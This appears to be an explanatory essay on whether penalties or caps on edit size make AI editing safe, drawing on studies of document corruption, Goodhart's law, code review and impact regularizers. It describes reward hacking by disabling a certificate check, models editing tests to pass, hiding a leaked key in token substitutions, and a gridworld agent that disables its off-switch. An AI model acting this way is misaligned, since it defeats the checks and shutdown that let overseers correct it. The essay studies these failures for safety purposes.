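Models made large edits even when Abdulhai and colleagues asked for only necessary corrections. The models increased the use of adjectives by 40 to 87 percent and cut pronouns by 31 to 56 percent. When students revised their own essays, the use of any part of speech typically changed by less than 5 percent.

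Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that models consistently alter a writer's meaning and often change an essay's conclusion even when asked to correct only grammar. Their examples support this finding better than their main measurement, which tracks how far each essay's embedding moves. All three models moved the essays in a common direction, while the students' own revisions moved them less and in various directions. But embeddings also reflect style, so a shift towards formal prose could produce part of this pattern without changing the essay's claims.

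Another complication is that the experts' comments covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so a model told to correct only grammar was also given advice about content. This can't be the whole explanation, because the changes in emotional language were even larger when the models worked without the comments.

A translation or a careful paraphrase can change nearly every word and keep the meaning, but these essays show that we can't assume a model's rewrite will. A reversal that takes only three words would stand out in an otherwise untouched essay, but it is easy to miss when the sentences around it have changed too.

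### Twenty edits to the same document

Errors can also build up when people repeatedly ask a model to edit the same document. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested this with real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, recipes and sheet music. They chose edits that a second instruction could undo. For example, a model first splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file sorted by date. A perfect model would return the original content, so anything lost or altered is an error.

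Each model made ten such round trips, or 20 edits, with nobody correcting its work. The table shows how much of the content survived, as an average score out of 100, for six of the 19 models.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
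| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The top three models lost about 25 percent on average. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits but were 16 points apart after 20, so a short trial is a poor guide to performance on a long job. Newer models have come out since and may well do better, given that only 16 months separate GPT-4o from GPT-5.4.

For the top three models, 81 to 86 percent of the total loss came from single round trips that lost at least 10 points, rather than from a steady accumulation of small errors. Many other round trips were nearly perfect, which could easily lead a user to stop checking. In the strongest models, most of the loss also came from content that was still present but wrong, so it would be hard to detect from the document's length.

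Edit distance only moderately tracked this damage, even though the ideal result was no change at all. Laban and colleagues wrote a program for each field that extracts and compares the content. For a recipe, changing 200g of butter to 800g lowers the score, but writing 0.2kg instead of 200g doesn't. The harmful change takes one character edit, while the harmless one takes four. Among documents of roughly the original length, the rank correlation between edit-distance similarity and the content score was about 0.40, compared with 0.47 for a GPT-5.4 judge.

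Large rewrites were not always harmful. In Python, 17 of the 19 models preserved essentially everything through all 20 edits, but in most other fields they didn't. Models made more errors on tasks that reorganised a whole document, such as splitting and merging, than on local changes to the text. Those tasks are also harder, so the size of the rewrite may not have caused the errors.

File-editing tools let a model replace one line without retyping the whole document, but the four models tested with a basic set of these tools had final scores about 6 points lower on average than without them. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* stresses that the set-up was simple and that the whole experiment was a stress test with little human checking. Working products can reduce the losses with repeated checks and specialised tools.

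Training models on these round trips is another option, but Laban and colleagues warn that a model could learn to return the document unedited, which would earn a perfect score for preservation. The trained Rust editor could similarly earn a good reward by changing nothing. Laban and colleagues suggest rewarding a model both for following the instruction and for preserving the content.

Some developers limit which parts of a document a model may change, rather than how much it may change. *RevGuard* (2026) treats each edit as a transaction under a fixed contract that the model can't quietly widen. If a user asks for a new title, the contract can block a patch that also deletes a citation, however small the deletion is. But if the user asks for changes to a recipe's ingredients, permission to edit the list doesn't by itself stop the model from changing 200g of butter to 800g.

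## What can a penalty or cap on change size guarantee?

A penalty on change size lowers a system's reward for every token it edits, while a cap forbids all edits above a fixed size. Let V(e) be the reward for an edit e before the penalty, d(e) its size in tokens and λ the penalty per token. The system picks the edit with the highest value of

V(e) − λ · d(e)

A penalty on edit size doesn't measure harm. It reduces harm only if harmful edits happen to be larger than the alternatives, or if the penalty is so high that the system stops editing, since changing nothing counts as an edit of size zero.

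### A one-token shortcut

Suppose a program misreads dates, so it rejects some valid security certificates. A sound repair fixes the date reading by changing 60 tokens and earns a reward of 8. A shortcut changes one token, turning "if expired" into "if False". This disables the check, so the program accepts expired certificates as well as valid ones. The shortcut still earns 7 because nearly all the tests use valid certificates.

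| Penalty per token | Sound repair | Shortcut | No change | System's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 7 | 0 | Sound repair |
| 0.01 | 7.4 | 6.99 | 0 | Sound repair |
| 0.02 | 6.8 | 6.98 | 0 | Shortcut |
| 1 | −52 | 6 | 0 | Shortcut |
| 8 | −472 | −1 | 0 | No change |

The repair and the shortcut score the same when 8 − 60λ = 7 − λ, or λ = 1/59 ≈ 0.017. The system makes the sound repair when there is no penalty, but disables the check at any penalty between 0.017 and 7 per token. A cap of 10 tokens can have the same effect, because it rules out the repair but allows the shortcut.

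The penalty helps when the harmful change is larger than the safe one. If a 60-token rewrite worth 8 would break another program and a safe one-token fix is worth 7, any penalty between 0.017 and 7 per token makes the system choose the safe fix. GPT-5.5's repair of the file-writing function, described earlier, was a rewrite of this kind.

A penalty can change how a system causes harm without preventing the harm. Someone could also disable the certificate check by writing a 40-token function that approves everything and calling it instead of the old one. If no sound repair is available and both versions earn 7, a penalty makes the system choose the one-token version, but the program accepts expired certificates either way. Deterring the one-token version takes a penalty above 7 per token, and the system would then make a 60-token repair only if it earned more than 420.

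A common way to choose λ is to start high and lower it until the system does what the designer wants. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) warn in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that a system can jump straight from doing nothing to unsafe behaviour if the steps are too large. In the certificate example, smaller steps wouldn't help, because the system does nothing until λ falls below 7 and then takes the shortcut. It makes the sound repair only when λ is less than 1/400 of that value, and a designer who sees most of the tests pass may stop long before then.

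Lowering λ gradually is much safer if every harmful option is penalized many times more than an adequate useful one. Edit distance doesn't provide this margin, because changing a single token can disable a check.

### Goodhart's law and edits chosen for their reward

Fewer than 4 percent of the one-line changes in the telephone-switch study introduced an error, but nobody had selected those changes for their reward per token. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

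Regressional Goodhart arises because an imperfect measure contains noise, so anyone who selects for the measure also selects for the noise. Manheim and Garrabrant write this as M = G + noise, where M is the measure and G is the goal. Selecting for M still raises G, but by less than it raises M. If the goal and the noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, a case that scores 4 points above average on M will be, on average, only 2 points above average on G.

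Selection can do worse if very large errors are common enough. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that G can then fall as M rises among the cases with the highest M. A reward with an edit penalty could well have such errors, because most small edits do little damage but a few, such as disabling a security check, do a great deal.

Extremal Goodhart is the failure of a pattern in cases unlike those where people observed it. Even if only one in a thousand possible one-token edits disables a check, a system that searches for the highest reward will select such an edit every time if those edits have the highest reward. The average harm from small edits may be low, but it doesn't predict the harm from the edit this system selects.

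Small changes may also be safe for reasons other than their size. A developer who changes one line is often correcting an isolated mistake in familiar code, and shortening a 60-token repair to one token doesn't make it that kind of change. This problem is called causal Goodhart, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example. If informative answers tend to be longer, a system that selects for length may produce longer answers that are no better.

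Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone with different goals exploits the measure. An attacker who knows the cap knows how large an edit can be before anyone looks at it. The intruder who added two lines to the Linux kernel could expect such a small change to look routine.

Penalties sometimes help. In the training experiment by Zhu and colleagues, where the correct repairs were always tiny, an edit penalty made a model's repairs smaller and more often correct.

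### How many texts a cap allows

A cap does guarantee a limit on the number of different results a system can produce. If the vocabulary has v tokens, the number of texts that differ from a text of n tokens in exactly k positions is

C(n, k) × (v − 1)^k

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k positions out of n. For a text of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, one substitution allows about 50 million texts. Specifying one of them takes about 26 bits. Three substitutions allow about 2 × 10^22 texts, or 74 bits. If the system can rewrite the whole text at the same length, the figure is about 15,600 bits.

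A cap on the number of edits limits how much information a system can hide in them. Suppose a system tries to leak a random 128-bit encryption key by substituting tokens in a 1,000-token report. Five substitutions can carry at most 121 bits, which isn't enough for every possible key, while six can carry 144. But three substitutions in each of two reports are also enough, so the cap has to cover all the reports together.

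A cap that allows few possible results also lets anyone with a reliable automatic test for harm check them all. At 10,000 texts per second, checking every possible single-token substitution takes less than an hour and a half, but checking every combination of three would take about 66 billion years.

The number of possible results doesn't limit how harmful any of them can be. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a one-bit choice about whether to press a button that cuts off electricity to a million houses.

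### Easier to review, and sometimes easier to undo

Reviewers generally work better on small changes. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) cites two studies that found review less effective for larger patches, though it notes that most open-source projects set no fixed limit on patch size. According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), large changes make it harder for reviewers to detect defects and lead to less useful comments.

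The pattern also holds for security defects. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compares reviews in the Chromium OS project that caught a security defect with reviews that missed one. Reviewers were more likely to miss a defect when the change touched more directories, and the number of directories was the best predictor among the nine factors that differed between the two groups.

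The largest of these studies, *Does Order Matter?* by Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), examined 330,343 pull requests (sets of changes that developers submit for review) from 182 GitHub projects. Each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds that a given file would receive any comment by about 8.7 percent, so going from two files to ten roughly halves those odds.

But files in very small requests were more likely to have hidden bugs than files in medium-sized ones. Rahman and colleagues counted a file as having a hidden bug if it was involved in a later bug fix. More than 60 percent of files in requests with two or three files had hidden bugs, compared with 35.1 percent in requests with ten files and more than 59 percent in those with over 20. The researchers suggest that a very small request can give reviewers too little context to judge it.

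That finding is weaker than it looks. The overall link between the number of files changed and later bugs was small, and a definition that marks more than half of all files as buggy is probably too broad. Small requests may also include many repairs to files that were already prone to bugs. The study excluded requests that changed only one file and measured size in files, so it can't show whether one-line changes are riskier than ten-line ones.

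Reviewers can still miss the danger in a small change if it depends on something outside the change. The certificate shortcut is easy to read, but judging it takes some knowledge of what the check protects. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) points out that understanding a change depends on knowledge the change doesn't contain. It also notes that most defects found in reviews concern how easy the code is to understand and modify, rather than what the program does.

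With a saved history, a developer can undo a 500-line change as easily as a one-line change. The main advantage of a small edit is that later work is less likely to depend on it.

Restoring a text doesn't undo what people or machines have already done with it. If a misplaced decimal point leads a nurse to give ten times the intended dose, correcting the text doesn't remove the drug from the patient's body. Some safeguards for AI agents therefore check the action itself, such as POLAR, which blocks actions that are hard to reverse and is mentioned in *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). The paper also cites a finding that leading AI agents repeated a write (an action that changes stored data) in 56 to 74 percent of cases where the outcome of their first attempt was still pending or the system had received the request twice. If the write is a payment, the two requests can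 be identical, so the edit distance between them is zero, but the customer pays twice.

### A cap on each edit doesn't limit a series

If each of m edits changes at most ε tokens, the final text can differ from the original by up to mε tokens. A system limited to one token per edit can therefore replace an entire 1,000-token text in 1,000 edits. The faulty image attack that Fort found exceeded its limit in this way.

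A series of edits can do harm much sooner than that. Suppose a settings file controls a boiler. One edit changes the alarm from "on" to "off", and another changes the pressure limit from 5 to 50. With the alarm on, someone would notice the rising pressure, and with the limit at 5, turning off the alarm does no immediate damage. Together, the two one-token edits could cause an explosion. A reviewer who considers each edit separately might approve both.

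Measuring every version against the original limits how far the file can move from it, but a cap of two tokens or more still allows both boiler edits. It also misses temporary changes. A system could raise the pressure limit, let the boiler run and then restore the old figure, leaving the file identical to the original. Adding up all the edits would catch this, but harmless corrections would also increase the total, so a long-running system would eventually have to stop work or ask for a new allowance.

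### Penalising changes to the world

Researchers have had similar problems trying to stop AI agents from causing damage as a side effect of their tasks. Amodei and colleagues imagine a robot that knocks over a vase in its path. A designer can penalise breaking vases but can't list everything else the robot might damage, so a general penalty on changing the environment looks attractive. They call the simplest version, a penalty on the distance between the world's current and initial states, "very naive". An agent with this penalty would also try to prevent changes caused by nature and people.

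Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues demonstrated this in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) with a gridworld, a simple simulation in which an agent moves between squares. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. When two of their penalties measured change from the starting state, the agent took the sushi off the belt to stop the person from eating it.

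Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing avoids this, but the distance still depends on how the designer describes the world. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which is constant if the description records only that it is on, but constantly changing if the description includes the position of each blade. Similarly, the edit distance between two texts depends on whether the symbols are words or characters. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) also warns that such penalties are probably sensitive to the choice of variables and distance.

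A more detailed description makes the problem worse, because every action changes the positions of countless particles. *Low impact agency* (2023) concludes that a meaningful definition of impact must depend on which changes people care about. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) propose comparing millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the Shanghai stock exchange's closing figures. The AI would incur a penalty if turning it on noticeably changed the probabilities of these facts. A powerful AI could hardly take over the world without affecting some of them, but a single wrong drug dose would probably not have a noticeable effect on any of them.

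Lindner and colleagues describe the closest parallel to the certificate example, a chemical plant where an AI system is rewarded for production and penalised for the mass of waste. If one reaction produces a small amount of toxic waste and another produces a larger amount of harmless oxygen, the penalty is smaller for the toxic one. Changing λ doesn't solve this, because a high value shuts the plant down and a lower one leaves the risk of a toxic release.

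### Penalising lost options

Relative reachability, introduced by Krakovna and colleagues, penalises an agent for making other states of the world harder to reach. Let R(x; s) be a number between 0 and 1 that is higher the more easily the agent can get from state x to state s. If x is the present state, x′ the state for comparison and N the number of possible states, the penalty is

(1/N) × Σ_s max(R(x′; s) − R(x; s), 0)

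If an action completely cuts off 30 of 100 states that the agent could otherwise have reached easily, the penalty is about 0.3.

In one gridworld, a box blocks the agent's way. The shortest path requires pushing the box down into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. The agent can instead push it right, which takes slightly longer but leaves the box movable. The agent can't exactly undo either push, because moving the box back leaves the agent on the other side of it. A penalty based only on whether the agent can return to the comparison state is therefore at its maximum for both pushes, and with this penalty the agent trapped the box. Relative reachability penalizes the push into the corner more because it makes more states unreachable. With that penalty, the agent pushed the box right and scored nearly perfectly.

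Attainable utility preservation looks at goals instead of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, give the agent a set of extra goals and define the penalty for action a in state s as

Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

where Q_i measures how well the agent could still pursue goal i after the action, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent pays for gaining abilities as well as for losing them. The extra goals needn't include the one the designer really cares about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and as few as five were enough.

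In one of Turner and colleagues' tests, an off-switch will shut the agent down after two steps unless the agent disables it. The agent must disable the switch to finish its task, but the designer wants it to accept the shutdown. Attainable utility preservation penalises disabling the switch heavily, because staying active would greatly increase the agent's ability to pursue almost any goal, and the agent left the switch alone. With relative reachability, which penalises only losses, the agent disabled it. Attainable utility preservation passed all five of the paper's tests and relative reachability passed three, though Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five if it used the same comparison state and penalised gains as well as losses.

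The off-switch test also shows how comparing outcomes one step at a time can fail. One step after disabling the switch, the agent has gained little over waiting, because it could still have disabled the switch on the next step. In a simplified calculation with the experiments' discount rate, this comparison gives a penalty of 1, whereas comparing disabling with an actual shutdown gives 250. A version without planning disabled the switch, while the version that passed looked several steps ahead.

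Both methods face serious objections. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that exact relative reachability is impractical beyond gridworlds because it compares all pairs of states. It also gives every state equal weight, although people care about some far more than others. Attainable utility preservation needs only a set of goals, and researchers have since applied it to more complex environments.

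Doing nothing can be a poor baseline for measuring an agent's impact. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing soon leads to a crash that would spill any coffee in the car, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling it. An agent that compares the world with what would have happened had it never acted may also undo its own work. In another gridworld, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt, then put it back to break because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. Comparing each action with inaction at that moment removes this incentive. But Lindner and colleagues point out that some undoing is good, such as closing a door after going out so that the wind doesn't knock over a vase.

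An agent might also avoid the penalty by building a second machine. As long as that machine never interferes with the agent's ability to pursue the extra goals, it can do damage elsewhere without changing the agent's own options.

For documents and code, a penalty on lost options could be large for deleting the only backup, even if the command is three tokens long, and zero for a 500-line formatting change. It would help less with a wrong dose in a medical record. Anyone can correct the number, so no option seems lost unless the system also predicts that a nurse will give that dose.

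### When a size limit works well

Tests can solve the problem in the certificate example by changing the rewards. If independent tests cover expired certificates properly, the shortcut might earn −5 instead of 7. The system then makes the sound repair at any penalty below 8/60, or about 0.13 per token, nearly eight times the earlier limit. The penalty also becomes useful, because any value above zero makes the system prefer the 60-token repair to a 200-token rewrite that would earn the same 8, so a reviewer has less to read.

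The combination works best against honest mistakes. Suppose developers make 1,000 one-line changes and 4 percent contain a fault, the upper end of the range in the telephone-switch study. If tests catch 80 percent of the 40 faults and reviewers catch half the rest, four remain. The calculation fails if a system tries many edits and keeps whichever passes the tests, because any fault in its final choice is one the tests miss.

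The tests also have to be independent of the edit. If the same developer writes the date handling and its tests, one misunderstanding about the date format can put the same mistake in both. If the system can edit the tests, it may need to edit only one more token to make a failing test pass. Locking the test files prevents this change, which a cap on edit size would allow.

Reviewers need to concentrate on the parts of a program where a fault would do the most damage, and to know those parts well. In the Chromium OS study, reviewers were more likely to catch a security defect the more often they had reviewed the same file, but general reviewing experience made no difference. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* also cites research which found that modules reviewed mostly by people without expertise in them tended to have more defects after release.

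A size limit can trigger a review instead of blocking a change. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a high impact penalty could prompt a system to ask its designer for feedback instead of just lowering its reward. A 30-token limit would then send the 60-token certificate repair to a person for approval. A separate rule requiring approval for every change to a security check would send the one-token shortcut to the same person.
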